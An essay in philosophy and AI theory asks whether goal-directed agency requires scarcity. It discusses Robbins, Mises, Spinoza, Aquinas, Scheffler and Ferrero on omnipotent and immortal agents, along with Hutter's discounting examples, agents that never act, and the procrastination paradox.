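# Does goal-directed agency in artificial intelligence require finite resources?

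## The question and what "finite resources" can mean

Goal-directed agency is a system's capacity to choose actions because of the outcomes they lead to, and to change those actions when circumstances change so that it still reaches the outcome. People have this capacity, many animals seem to, and engineers now build software that behaves as though it does. Computer scientists commonly use the word "agent" broadly, for any system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them.

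Every agent observed so far has had finite time, memory, energy and computing power. Some philosophers and AI researchers think agency requires such limits, because goals, priorities and meaning exist only for a system that can run short of something. Their opponents think limits only make goals harder to reach. In their view, a system with unlimited processing, which finishes any computation it needs before it must act and does so without using up any resources, could still pursue goals. Those goals could even be coherent, meaning that the system's preferences would fit a single ranking of outcomes, with no cycle in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

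### The argument from scarcity to goals

The case for necessity, written out in steps, runs roughly like this:

1. A system with limited means cannot do or have everything it wants, so it must choose.
2. A system that must choose needs priorities, an order in which some options come before others.
3. Priorities make some things matter to the system more than other things do.
4. If nothing matters to a system more than anything else, it has no goals.

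A system that never ran short of anything would therefore have no goals.

The economist Lionel Robbins supplied most of steps 1 and 2 in 1932, in *The Subject-Matter of Economics*. He considers a man alone who divides his day between earning and resting. The man has to choose because he wants both, has too little of either to satisfy him, and can spend any given hour on one or the other. If any of these conditions is missing, he doesn't have to choose. Manna from heaven may be scarce, but if nobody can trade it or save it for later, there is nothing to decide about it. Air has many uses, but there is so much of it that nobody gives up anything else by breathing it. A person with "ample time and ample means" for two projects doesn't have to give up either. Robbins adds that the man's behaviour has the form of choice whether or not he deliberates, so a machine could meet the description too.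 The Austrian-school economist Ludwig von Mises went further, writing that where people lack nothing, "there is no need for any action" (quoted in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations*, 2026).

The four steps show that limits lead to choice and choice to priorities. For the conclusion to follow, step 1 would have to be that *only* a system with limited means must choose, and whether that is true depends on what "choose" means. For Robbins, choosing involves giving something up. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also call agency "fundamentally about choice", but they tie goal-directedness to a drive to pursue goals and a capacity for preferences about the environment. Choice in that sense can be selection without sacrifice, as when a host with an endless wine cellar pours red for a guest who prefers it.

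Step 4 has a similar gap. Robbins's person with ample means still wants two things, and gets both. Scarcity sorts wants that are already there. The Austrian formalisation has the same order built into it: action and a ranking of ends come first, and scarcity enters afterwards as a separate axiom,

∃a, t, α, β, x (α ≠ β ∧ Avail(a, α, t) ∧ Avail(a, β, t) ∧ Use(α, x) ∧ Use(β, x)).

Under the axiom, at some time *t* some actor *a* can take either of two different actions, α and β, that draw on the same resource *x*. Without the axiom, there is no economic problem, but the ranking of ends remains. Someone who thinks goal-directed agency requires finite resources can reply that a ranking that never affects a choice isn't really a priority. For example, preferring bread to cake means little for someone who always gets both. Much of the dispute depends on whether that reply is right.

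The best-known support for step 3 comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that love, work and achievement count as values for us "because of their role in our finite and bounded lives". In *Agency and time*, Luca Ferrero (2022) quotes this remark and accepts that some kind of finitude is needed, but doubts that it has to be death.

Different cases test different steps. Thought experiments about an omnipotent being, an immortal person, or people with endless time or money remove limits to test whether choice (step 1), a usable ranking (step 2) and a sense that things matter (step 3) remain. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computation, tests step 4. The giant lookup table, an imaginary machine that stores a response to every possible situation, also tests step 4. Researchers can test step 2 experimentally. They have built limits into a simulated world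 called Tileworld and a reasoning system called NARS, and they can vary a language model's computation and observe what changes. Machines that must keep themselves running test step 3 by adding a threat to survival.

### What can run short

"Finite resources" is a loose phrase. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) gives an agent separate budgets for observing, acting, computing and remembering. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists information, resources, authority and time. Authority, meaning what the agent has permission to do, limits its options but never runs out, so it is more like a rule of the situation than a resource. That leaves six limits: observation, action, computation, memory, time and knowledge. Each can be varied separately in a thought experiment or an engineered system.

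| What is limited | Everyday example | What unlimited processing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A tourist wants the shortest route past twelve sights, and there are 479,001,600 orders to compare. | The limit disappears. |
| Memory | A waiter can hold six orders in his head and loses the seventh. | The limit disappears. |
| Time | A student has ten minutes left in an exam and two essays to write. | Thinking takes no time; writing still does. |
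| Energy or means of survival | A hiker has one bottle of water and a day's walk to the next well. | The limit remains. |
| Opportunities for action | Two friends marry on the same afternoon in different cities. | The limit remains. |
| Knowledge | A card player cannot see the other hands. | The limit remains. |

Only the limits in the top two rows disappear completely when processing is unlimited. A machine with unlimited processing is therefore still far from a being without limits, and an argument about one does not carry over to the other.

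Running out of energy or money differs from running out of memory because it can end an agent's pursuit of a goal altogether. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats the bankruptcy of a financial firm and the starvation of an animal as the same kind of problem: the agent has a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and running out of a resource may interrupt its actions. The paper examines how that threat shifts the agent's preferences about survival and risk. Because the agent has a utility function from the start, the result concerns how scarcity reshapes goals and leaves open whether scarcity creates them.

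The two weddings illustrate what Ferrero calls structural scarcity of opportunities, in which choosing one option permanently rules out another that nothing can replace. Neither a faster computer nor a longer life would remove this scarcity.

Limits on knowledge are easy to overlook. Unlimited processing lets an agent work out everything that follows from its observations, but it doesn't provide new ones. The card player would know the exact odds of every hand her opponent might hold, but she could still lose because she wouldn't know which one he had.

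### Three strengths of "necessary"

Someone who claims that agency needs finite resources may mean that this is true by definition, that it is true in any physically possible world, or that it is true of how agents actually arise. The three claims need different evidence.

If agency requires finite resources by definition, then an agent without limits is a contradiction in terms. Mises's remark about action reads this way. A single coherent description of an unlimited system with a goal would refute the claim, even if nobody could build the system. Current usage in computer science offers the claim little support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven influential definitions of an AI agent, none of which mentions a limit on resources. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, come closer by defining goal-directedness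 partly as the capacity to deploy internal resources, such as energy or thought, towards goals. But a system can deploy a resource without running short of it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* includes limits more explicitly. Its agent pursues a goal under constraints and behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. This makes limits part of the standard for judging an agent's decisions rather than a condition for having a goal.

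Physics rules out unlimited processing. A system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least πħ/2*E* to pass from one distinguishable state to another (ħ is Planck's reduced constant), so it can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations a second, whether its parts work in parallel or in sequence. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this formula to the entire mass-energy of one kilogram and gets about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A system's entropy similarly limits its memory. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* lists two further constraints. Information cannot travel faster than light, and erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits in its whole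 history, leaving aside what gravity might store. An agent that receives one of ten signals at each step faces 10¹²⁰ possible histories after 120 steps. A complete policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, would therefore take all of the universe's operations even at one operation per history. These limits don't settle whether agency requires finite resources as a conceptual matter, because something physically impossible can still be logically possible. *Supermachines and Superminds* describes logically possible machines such as the accelerating Turing machine, which takes half as long over each step as over the one before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Engineers learn what friction does by calculating how a block would slide without it, and imagining an agent without a limit on processing can similarly show which parts of agency depend on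 that limit.

As a claim about physics, it is trivially true that agency requires finite resources, because every physical agent is finite. Stones are finite too, so this fact explains nothing about goals. A substantive physical claim must identify a limit that some physical systems have and others lack. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) does this by arguing that sophisticated agency requires mortal, and therefore analog, computation, which is absent in "immortal" computers that share knowledge easily and without loss. That claim could be false even though every physical system is finite.

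The weakest claim is that the goals of living things took shape under scarcity. Chai and Railton point out that even the earliest organisms with agency had to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce, and we descend from those organisms. This doesn't show that a goal with another history, such as one that a programmer writes down, also needs scarcity. *AGI Needs Hunger* starts from a constraint that all biological intelligence shares, metabolic scarcity, and concludes that artificial general intelligence will require something analogous. Since the premise covers only living agents but the conclusion covers every possible route to general intelligence, the argument needs a reason why the engineered routes must resemble the biological one.

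### Two standards of agency

The answer also depends on how much a system must do to count as an agent. On a behavioural standard, reliably steering towards an outcome is enough. The philosopher Fermín Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes such steering as a combination of persistence (holding a course despite disturbances) and plasticity (changing course to allow for them). A cheetah chasing a gazelle has both, because it would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. An experimenter can test for this by changing either the circumstances or the goal, keeping the other fixed, and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes to suit. The test does not require the system to have human-like beliefs, and neither do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

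Guided missiles and thermostats have goals in this sense, but Fulda does not call them agents because their goals come from their designers. On his stricter standard, a goal must arise from what the system itself needs or values, rather than be assigned by a designer or user. The definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect differ on the same point, with agents meeting their "design objectives" in one and pursuing their "own agenda" in another. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions and see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner has some. They accept that people set most AI systems' goals from outside, but add that the idea of agency does not require this.

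AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It developed its own model for evaluating positions and produced moves that nobody had taught it. If the opponent changes plan, its moves change too, and they still tend towards checkmate. It is therefore goal-directed by the behavioural standard, but not by the stricter one, since winning was the engineers' goal and nothing happens to the program if it loses.

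If the limit on processing were removed, the program could follow every line of play to the end and would know whether each position was won, drawn or lost. It would no longer need an evaluation model, which stands in for calculations too long to carry out. The rough priorities that guide an ordinary chess program, such as keeping the queen and sheltering the king, would disappear along with the model. The program would still choose winning moves over losing ones, so on the behavioural standard it would still have a goal.

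On the stricter standard, the same change proves nothing, because the program had no goal of its own to lose. The ordinary program has limited computation and must focus its search on the more promising moves, yet it still has only an assigned goal. Scarce computation is therefore not enough to produce a goal of one's own, and anyone who holds the stricter standard and still accepts the argument from scarcity needs a different limit. *AGI Needs Hunger* proposes energy, arguing that current systems optimise objectives that others specify and remain "fundamentally unmotivated", with no internal pressure to persist. On this view, the relevant limit is precariousness, meaning that a system stops existing unless it keeps acting to maintain itself.

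## An omnipotent being and an immortal person

### A being that lacks nothing

Long before computers existed, philosophers asked whether a being without limits could have goals, because theologians described God as both perfect and purposeful. The omnipotent being they described has unlimited time, energy, knowledge and power. If a being can have goals only when it can run short of something, an omnipotent being has no goals.

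Baruch Spinoza accepted that conclusion in the appendix to Part I of his *Ethics*, published in 1677. He observes that people act to get what is useful to them, so when they find useful things they did not make, such as eyes for seeing and a sun for light, they suppose that someone made these for a purpose too. Spinoza thinks a perfect being cannot have purposes, because "if God acts for an object, he necessarily desires something which he lacks". His God has unlimited power and causes everything that exists, but has no goals. The world follows from God's nature by necessity, just as it follows from the nature of a triangle that its angles add up to two right angles.

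Ludwig von Mises came to a similar view through economics. In *Human Action* (1949), he defines contentment as a state that cannot lead to action, and holds that people act only because of "some uneasiness" about how things are. He later applies this to an almighty being. If the being were contented, it would not act, and if it were discontented, it could put everything right in a single act and would never need to act again. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962), Mises rules out even that single act, because an almighty being can make any state of affairs satisfactory without using means, and Mises takes acting to be the use of means to reach an end.

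The argument that an omnipotent being would not act depends largely on Mises's definition of action as the use of means. Mises mocks the utopian writer Charles Fourier for imagining an ocean of lemonade. Suppose an almighty being prefers lemonade to salt water, and the oceans turn to lemonade as soon as it wishes. It has used no means, so by Mises's definition it has not acted. Omnipotence has removed the work and planning normally needed to get what one wants, but the oceans still contain lemonade because the being preferred it.

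Mises also doubts that anyone can fully think through the idea of omnipotence. He asks whether an almighty being could make something that it could never later interfere with. If it could, its power would be limited from then on, and if it couldn't, its power is already limited. He thinks omniscience raises a similar problem, because a being that knows the whole future cannot change it. If Mises is right about these paradoxes, his almighty being is a poor test case, because a contradictory description implies anything, including that the being has goals and that it has none. Spinoza's argument is less vulnerable to this problem, since it requires only a being that lacks nothing.

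### Does a goal imply a lack?

Thomas Aquinas answered Spinoza's argument four centuries before Spinoza made it. In Question 44 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, written in the 1260s, he asks whether God is the purpose of all things. He considers the objection that acting for an end seems to imply needing it, and God needs nothing. Aquinas replies that only an imperfect agent acts for what it needs, meaning an agent that other things can also act on and that acts to acquire something. God has nothing to acquire and intends only to share his own goodness. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas contrasts a king who fights to win a city with God, who acts "in view of bestowing something".

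People sometimes act this way too. A retired teacher who teaches a neighbour's child long division learns no arithmetic from it. She still has a goal, and she tries a different explanation when the child gets lost.

Spinoza knew this reply from the theologians of his day, who distinguished acting from want, to get something one needs, from acting for "assimilation", to make other things more like oneself. He answers that before the creation God had nothing but himself to act for. If God made creatures to share his goodness with them, then he lacked creatures and wanted them.

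That answer confuses two meanings of "lack". The word can mean that something is absent, as the child's skill at long division is before the lesson, or that someone needs it. Any goal of bringing something about implies that the thing is absent, but not that the agent needs it. The teacher would be no worse off if the child never learned. Spinoza could insist that an unfulfilled wish is a kind of need. But then "every goal implies a lack" would mean only that an agent with an unfulfilled goal has not yet fulfilled it, which is true but implies nothing about perfect beings.

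Some goals do not even require something to be missing. A man may weed his garden every Saturday to keep it exactly as he likes it, though the garden never falls short of what he wants. A defender of Mises, writing for the Mises Institute, argues that it would be an abuse of language to call someone completely at ease with a possible future that he acts to prevent. On this view, the gardener is uneasy about the weeds that would otherwise come up. This keeps Mises's formula but changes its meaning, because the uneasiness now concerns something that has not happened and never will if he keeps weeding. A being that lacked nothing could have the same attitude towards every world worse than its own. Aquinas gives God this sort of work in a later part of the *Summa*, which discusses how God conserves and governs what he has made.

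Mises could answer that an almighty gardener would make the garden permanently weedproof and then have nothing left to do. The gardener might still be ready to step in if a weed appeared. The behavioural standard asks how a system would respond if circumstances changed, so this readiness is enough for a goal by that standard. Someone who thinks a goal must show itself in what an agent actually does will say that the gardener had a goal only for the instant it took to weedproof the garden.

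Even if Spinoza and Mises are right that every goal implies a lack, the argument from scarcity does not follow, because lacking something is different from having limited means of getting it. A thirsty hiker beside a mountain spring lacks water in her body but has more in front of her than she could ever drink, so she has a goal without scarcity. Spinoza and Mises tie goals to desire, whereas the argument from scarcity ties them to limited means. A being could have a desire that returned every day and unlimited means of satisfying it.

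### Scheffler's argument from the limits of time

An immortal person is easier to imagine than God and makes a clearer test, because she lacks only one of the usual limits. Her life never ends, but her mind and body are ordinary. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, cited on this point by a writer for the Mises Institute, notes that a body can do only one thing at a time, so doing anything means giving up something else.

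In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that a person who could not die would have no life in the sense that matters to us. John Danaher, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, separates three considerations in the argument. The first is that a human life has stages, and what counts as an achievement depends on the stage. Learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for most adults. The second is that ideas such as illness, danger, safety and health get much of their content from our knowledge that we can die at any moment and certainly will in the end. The third is that we make decisions knowing that time is short, so doing one thing means giving up another.

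Scheffler's remarks on decisions bear most directly on goals. *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* (Ferrero, 2015) quotes the main passages. Scheffler calls time the ultimate scarce resource, and thinks its limits "force upon us the need to establish priorities" about what is worth doing and caring about. Without those limits, he writes, it is at best unclear how far ideas of value would guide us at all. Elsewhere in the book he makes the stronger claim that only mortal beings can be guided by values. He reasons that death makes time scarce, that scarce time forces us to set priorities, and that our values depend on our need to set them. *The Legacy Paradox*, an essay for the Templeton Foundation, compares Scheffler's view that questions of value arise where time is scarce to John Rawls's view that questions of justice arise where goods are moderately scarce.

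In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler holds that it is reasonable to fear death, even though we need to die if we are to stay confident that what we do is worth doing. His argument is about a person who cannot die, so Danaher points out that it doesn't directly apply to people who hope to stop ageing but could still die in an accident.

The novelist Ayn Rand also tied values to mortality. The writer who cites Hoppe objects that, on her view, a mortal man who wrongly thought himself immortal would have no values. People who believe they will live for ever plainly do value things. The objection applies to Scheffler as well, since he is concerned with how we understand our lives as well as how long they last. But the example of these believers is fairly weak evidence, because most people who expect eternal life also expect their present life to end, and so have limited time for what they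 want to do in it.

Another famous argument against immortality, by Bernard Williams, concludes that endless life would be undesirable, not that it is inconceivable. As Roman Altshuler explains in *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality*, Williams thought that an immortal would either change until she no longer recognised her earlier self or keep the same character and become unbearably bored. But an immortal who was bored after ten thousand years would still have had goals for at least part of that time.

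### Paths that close for good

Niko Kolodny answers all three considerations in *That I Should Die and Others Live*, a comment printed in Scheffler's book. An endless life could have endlessly many stages. An immortal could still suffer loss and injury, and these might be worse for her than for us. Time can be scarce even in an endless life, and other things can be scarce too. Kolodny concludes that Scheffler has shown, at most, that immortals might not have *human* values.

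Ferrero agrees, and works out in detail what kind of scarcity an endless life could contain. He pictures an agent's life as a route through a space of possible situations. The route forks at each decision, and each branch forks again. Every branch has its own people, places, experiences, successes and failures. Some situations were out of reach from the beginning, and others become unreachable only because of what the agent chose or what happened to her.

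When an agent chooses one option, she may permanently lose something that another offered. Ferrero calls this a permanent opportunity cost. It differs from the cost of changing one's mind, such as having to drive back after taking the wrong road. Opportunities are structurally scarce when a choice has a permanent opportunity cost, as on the afternoon of the two weddings.

Let *R*(*s*) be everything that an agent in situation *s* could still do or experience. A choice that takes her from *s* to *s′* has a permanent opportunity cost if *R*(*s*) contains something that has no equivalent in *R*(*s′*). The number and quality of her options make no difference, so there is structural scarcity even if no sensible person would take any of the options she loses. The length of her life matters only if it changes what she can still do or experience.

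Suppose that Mira and all her friends are immortal. One friend is conducting the first performance of her symphony in Vienna tonight. Another is launching a boat in Lisbon that he spent thirty years building. The orchestra can play the symphony again and the boat can sail again, but each has only one first time. Mira wants to be at both but can't, so she has to decide which friend's evening matters more to her. She may regret missing the other even if she decides well. In Ferrero's view, such regret requires only the loss of something valuable, not a mistake.

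If the two events were an ordinary concert that the orchestra repeats every Thursday and a boat trip that leaves every Friday, Mira would lose nothing by starting with either. Ferrero calls such a situation structurally abundant, and gives three conditions for it:

1. Choosing one option over another has no permanent opportunity cost, either because the options are equivalent or because the agent can always come back to the one she passed up.
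2. Errors and delays do no lasting harm.
3. The agent has enough time and ability to go through all the options in any order, even allowing for errors and delays.

An agent faces scarcity if taking one option closes another for good, and abundance if all its options stay open, regardless of how many options it has or how good they are. For example, an agent with only two options, both terrible, has abundance if both stay open.

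Under these definitions, scarcity and a finite life do not imply each other. Mira's evening shows that opportunities can be scarce even if time is not finite. A finite life also does not guarantee scarcity. A man might live for eighty years in a place with forty books and a lake, free to read or swim whenever he likes. If he has done everything several times over by the age of fifty, his remaining years bring him no new opportunities, so his time is finite but not scarce. Ferrero adds that this holds only if repetition eventually stops adding value. If the man's hundredth reading of a favourite novel gives him something that the ninety-ninth did not, an early death would still deprive him of it. Ferrero also writes at one point that finitude entails scarcity, which does not fit the conclusion drawn here.

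Scheffler's argument should therefore begin with the fact that some choices are irreversible, which forces people to set priorities. Death is one of several reasons why those choices are irreversible. The rest of his reasoning still holds. Ferrero himself thinks that deliberation, risk, urgency and achievement make sense only under structural scarcity.

But structural scarcity, like the scarcity Robbins described, only makes an agent rank wants it already has. Ferrero counts options as equivalent only if they match in the experiences, encounters and achievements they offer, the effort they take and the outcomes they lead to. Hardly any option has an equivalent by that standard, since even tomorrow's cup of coffee differs a little from today's. Nearly every choice therefore rules out something permanently, but people rarely mind, and Mira has to set priorities only because she cares about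 premieres.

### Would endless time reopen every path?

The strongest objection Ferrero considers is that an immortal person would eventually get back everything she missed. The immortals in Jorge Luis Borges's story know "that in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men". If so, Mira only has to wait for another symphony, another friend and another first night, so similar to the ones she missed that the difference is negligible. Every loss would be temporary, and an endless life would be one of abundance.

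Ferrero replies that this does not follow from endless time alone. Time could go on for ever while the same events recur in a cycle, or while events keep moving in one direction without ever returning to an earlier state. Mira gets a second chance at everything only if every combination of events eventually occurs, which the philosophers who equate immortality with abundance assume without argument. Similarly, the decimal 0.101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, goes on for ever without repeating and never contains a 2.

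Another objection is that an immortal would eventually settle into a small set of options that always stayed open. The philosopher Aaron Smuts argues that immortals with fixed abilities would run out of things to accomplish. Ferrero asks why their abilities should be fixed, and why even fixed abilities should rule out a project that can continue indefinitely. He calls this outcome the "end of history" and says that anyone who thinks it is inevitable would have to show that it happens in all possible circumstances.

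An immortal person in a world with finitely many distinct situations must eventually stop losing options permanently. A situation here covers everything about her and her surroundings, including her memories. Each permanent loss removes at least one situation from those she can still reach, and no later choice can bring it back, so she can suffer only finitely many such losses. After the last one, which might take an extremely long time to arrive, anything she passes up will remain available to her. Her choices can keep causing permanent losses forever only if she never dies and the world has infinitely many distinct situations.

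Ferrero can accept this. He claims only that an endless life under endless scarcity is conceivable, and says it might be possible only in a universe very remote from ours. That is enough to answer Scheffler, who held that the idea of such a life was confused. But the immortal person is a less pure case than she first appears, because although she is no longer limited by death, she still faces permanent losses only if her world keeps supplying new things to lose.

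### What is left under full abundance

Suppose now that all three of Ferrero's conditions hold for an immortal baker. Her flour never runs out, she can replace any loaf that burns, and every recipe will always be available. Ferrero thinks that she still exercises a minimal form of agency. She cannot do everything at once, so a distant goal requires several steps in the right order, such as kneading the dough before baking it. If the oven goes cold, she relights it. But nothing is urgent, no mistake does lasting harm, and she could put off baking forever without losing the chance to do it.

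This is plainly goal-directed agency by the behavioural standard, because the baker acts for the sake of bread and changes what she does when something gets in the way. She also has to work out how to make bread. Deliberating about how to get something does not require scarcity, although deliberating about what to sacrifice does, so Ferrero goes too far when he says that deliberation makes sense only under scarcity.

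Things can also still matter to an immortal person. Ferrero says that pain, disappointed hopes and the loss of other people's respect do not depend on how long a life lasts. Pain hurts at the time, whatever comes later, and an unmet hope is a disappointment today even if it is fulfilled next year. The same applies to abundance. If the baker will always have both a mattress and a stone floor to sleep on, she gives up nothing for good by choosing the mattress, but she will still choose it every night because the floor hurts. Her ranking of the two affects what she does without forcing a sacrifice, which is a counterexample to the idea that a ranking becomes a real priority only when it forces one.

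The immortal person lacks much of what makes human agency feel weighty, such as deadlines, risks, hard choices and regret over missed chances. Ferrero allows that a full account of agency might also have to require that an agent be in danger of failing to hold herself together as a single rational agent and so ceasing to exist. Heideggerian arguments about machines contain related ideas. He stresses that an agent could face that danger forever without succumbing to it, so even this condition would require only that she *could* die.

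The omnipotent being has less abundance than the baker in one respect, even though it does not need to take steps in order. Aquinas, like most theologians, held that omnipotence does not include the power to make contradictions true. If God makes a world where nobody ever suffers, that world cannot also contain someone who showed courage in suffering. Waiting would not help, because if anyone suffers at any time, it is not a world where nobody ever suffers. A being that valued both would have to give one up permanently, even with unlimited time, energy, knowledge and power. Mises thought that an almighty being would be under no pressure to choose, but he considered only the pressure that comes from weakness, and not the pressure that comes from goods that exclude each other however strong the chooser is.

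## Agents with endless time or endless money

The immortal baker could put off baking forever, but she had no reason to. Some agents have a reason to wait at every step of an endless life, and so never act. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives a simple example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006). At each step, an agent takes either action *a* or action *b*. Only its first *b* earns a reward, which is (*k* − 1)/*k* if the agent takes it at step *k*. The reward is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, and 0.999 at step 1,000.

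If the agent lives for *m* steps, it does best to wait until the last one. Hutter then lets *m* grow without limit, so the best time to stop waiting gets later and later. The result, which he sums up as "Immortal agents are lazy", is that the agent takes *a* at every step and earns nothing, although it could have earned as close to 1 as it liked.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an earlier example, a "lazy" agent that gets reward only from holidays and earns *l* days of holiday for every √*l* days of work in a row. If the agent has 42 days to live, it does best to work for 6 days and rest for 36. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only 28 days of rest. Because longer spells of work earn proportionately more holiday, an agent that lives forever keeps working and never takes any. Hutter assumes unlimited computation here, on the way to defining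 AIXI, and the agent knows the rules of its world exactly, so more computation would not help it.

The agent still has its goal. Hutter finds the best action for each finite lifespan and then lets the lifespan grow. Suppose we instead give the agent an endless life from the start and compare complete policies. "Act at step 2" earns a half, "act at step 3" earns two thirds, and so on, while "never act" earns 0 and ties for last place with "act at step 1". This ranking has no cycles, and it settles which of any two policies is better. But no policy is best, so the agent cannot follow the instruction "choose the best policy". Even so, an agent that compared whole policies would have no reason to wait forever.

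### What discounting changes

The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. In the first example, waiting from step *k* to step *k* + 1 then pays only if

γ · *k*/(*k* + 1) > (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Multiplying both sides by *k*(*k* + 1) gives γ*k*² > *k*² − 1, which rearranges to

*k* < 1/√(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.95 the right-hand side is about 4.5. Waiting is better than acting at steps 1 to 4 but not at step 5, so the agent acts at step 5 and earns 0.8. For γ = 0.999 it acts at step 32 and earns about 0.97, and for γ = 0.99999 it acts at step 317. The number of steps it waits grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

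Hutter notes that γ can stand for the agent's chance of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.95 then has a life expectancy of 20 steps, and one with γ = 0.999 has 1,000. In this example, each agent acts after a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of its life expectancy. The calculation is the same for an agent that cannot die but cares less about later rewards, so the example does not by itself support Scheffler's view that we set priorities because we die.

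Maximising average reward over an endless life would not work as an alternative. Hutter points out that changing a finite number of rewards does not change this average, so the agent could waste its first million steps without lowering it.

Hutter measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks by its effective horizon. Let γ*ₖ* be the weight on a reward at step *k*, and Γ*ₖ* the sum of all the weights from step *k* onwards. The effective horizon at step *k* is the smallest *h* for which Γ*ₖ₊ₕ* ≤ ½Γ*ₖ*, which is the number of steps it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half or less. The table below applies his formulas to five sets of weights. The last column shows when an agent with each set of weights would act in his first example.

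| Weight on a reward at step *k* | Effective horizon at step *k* | When the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step *m*, then 0 | Half the steps that remain | Step *m* |
| 0.95^*k* | 14 steps | Step 5 |
| 0.999^*k* | 693 steps | Step 32 |
| 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) | *k* steps | Step 2 |
| 1/*k*^1.1 | About 1,023*k* steps | Step 2 |

In the last two rows, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter finds this appealing because nobody has to fix a time scale in advance, and he remarks that people aged *k* seldom plan for more than the next *k* years. But an agent that looks far ahead may still be unwilling to wait. At step 2, the agent in the bottom row gives half its weight to rewards more than a thousand steps away, yet it acts at once, because a reward at step 3 counts for 36 per cent less than the same reward at step 2.

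### A horizon that moves with the agent

Each weight in the table is assigned to a fixed time step, so a reward at step 100 has the same weight whether the agent considers it at step 1 or step 99. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls such discounting time consistent because the agent never changes how much it values a given reward.

The agent can delay forever even if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose it considers only the present step and the next. At step *k*, it compares a reward of (*k* − 1)/*k* for acting now with *k*/(*k* + 1) for acting one step later. The later reward is larger, so it plans to wait one step and then act. It makes the same plan at every step, so it never acts. With a longer window, it always plans to act at the last step in the window, which moves one step later each time the agent waits.

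Hutter notes that chess programs often use a moving window because it keeps the search small. This way of saving computation produces the same failure as an endless life. If limited computation were what made agents pursue their goals, an agent with a moving window should not fail this way.

People can fall into the same pattern. In *Rational procrastination*, Schwarz describes a Professor Procrastinate who puts off an overdue phone call to play a computer game, because he values present pleasure more than future pleasure and a few more hours of delay hardly matter. The same reasoning applies in the afternoon, so he keeps playing.

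Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, recorded this behaviour in a simulated agent. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4, or work on a task that paid 1,000 after six uninterrupted steps and nothing before. In one run they used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away has weight 1/(1 + κ*d*), with κ set to 1.8. At all 200 steps the agent planned to take the 4 now and start the task at the next step, so it never started. It collected 792 in total when it could have had 33,000. Under geometric discounting, which multiplies by the same γ at every step, the researchers recorded no departures from plan. The agents took the small reward throughout unless γ was high enough to make them patient, in which case they did the task.

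The value of κ in this result is not very reliable. According to the formula printed in the paper, the agent would lose more than 10 points of present value and gain 4 by delaying the task one step, so it should have started at once. The run is still a clear example of an agent that keeps making a sensible-looking plan and never carries it out.

### Wine that always improves, and a button that anyone can press

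The philosopher John Pollock posed the problem in 1983 with an example about wine. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), he says that ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. He asks when we should drink it. Any year seems too early because the wine will be better later, but someone who always waits will never drink it.

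The wine example also shows that discounting can fail. If the wine gets 10 per cent better every year and its owner uses γ = 0.95, each year of waiting multiplies the bottle's present value by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, so he waits forever. Discounting worked in Hutter's example because the reward could never exceed 1. Leike therefore assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the discount weights have a finite sum, and that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. Under these assumptions, every environment has an optimal policy.

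In the procrastination paradox, waiting brings no benefit. An agent wants someone to press a button at some time and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave it to its successor, a later version of itself with the same goal. If the agent can prove that a later version will press the button, it does not need to do so itself. But its successor can reason the same way, and so can every version after that, so the button may never be pressed.

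Suppose each version presses exactly when no later version will. If version 5 presses, no later version does. But then no version after 6 presses, so version 6 should press under the rule, which is a contradiction. If no version ever presses, version 1 should have pressed. No pattern of pressing fits the rule, so extra computing power cannot find one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains of trust. The theorem concerns an infinite series of mathematical theories, each of which includes Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. All these theories have only nonstandard models, so they hold only for number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a system, "someone presses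 the button at step *n*" can be true for an *n* that no clock ever reaches. Every version could therefore prove that someone will press the button even if nobody ever does.

The paradox matters for any agent that improves itself, because it has to rely on successors whose reasoning it cannot fully follow. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

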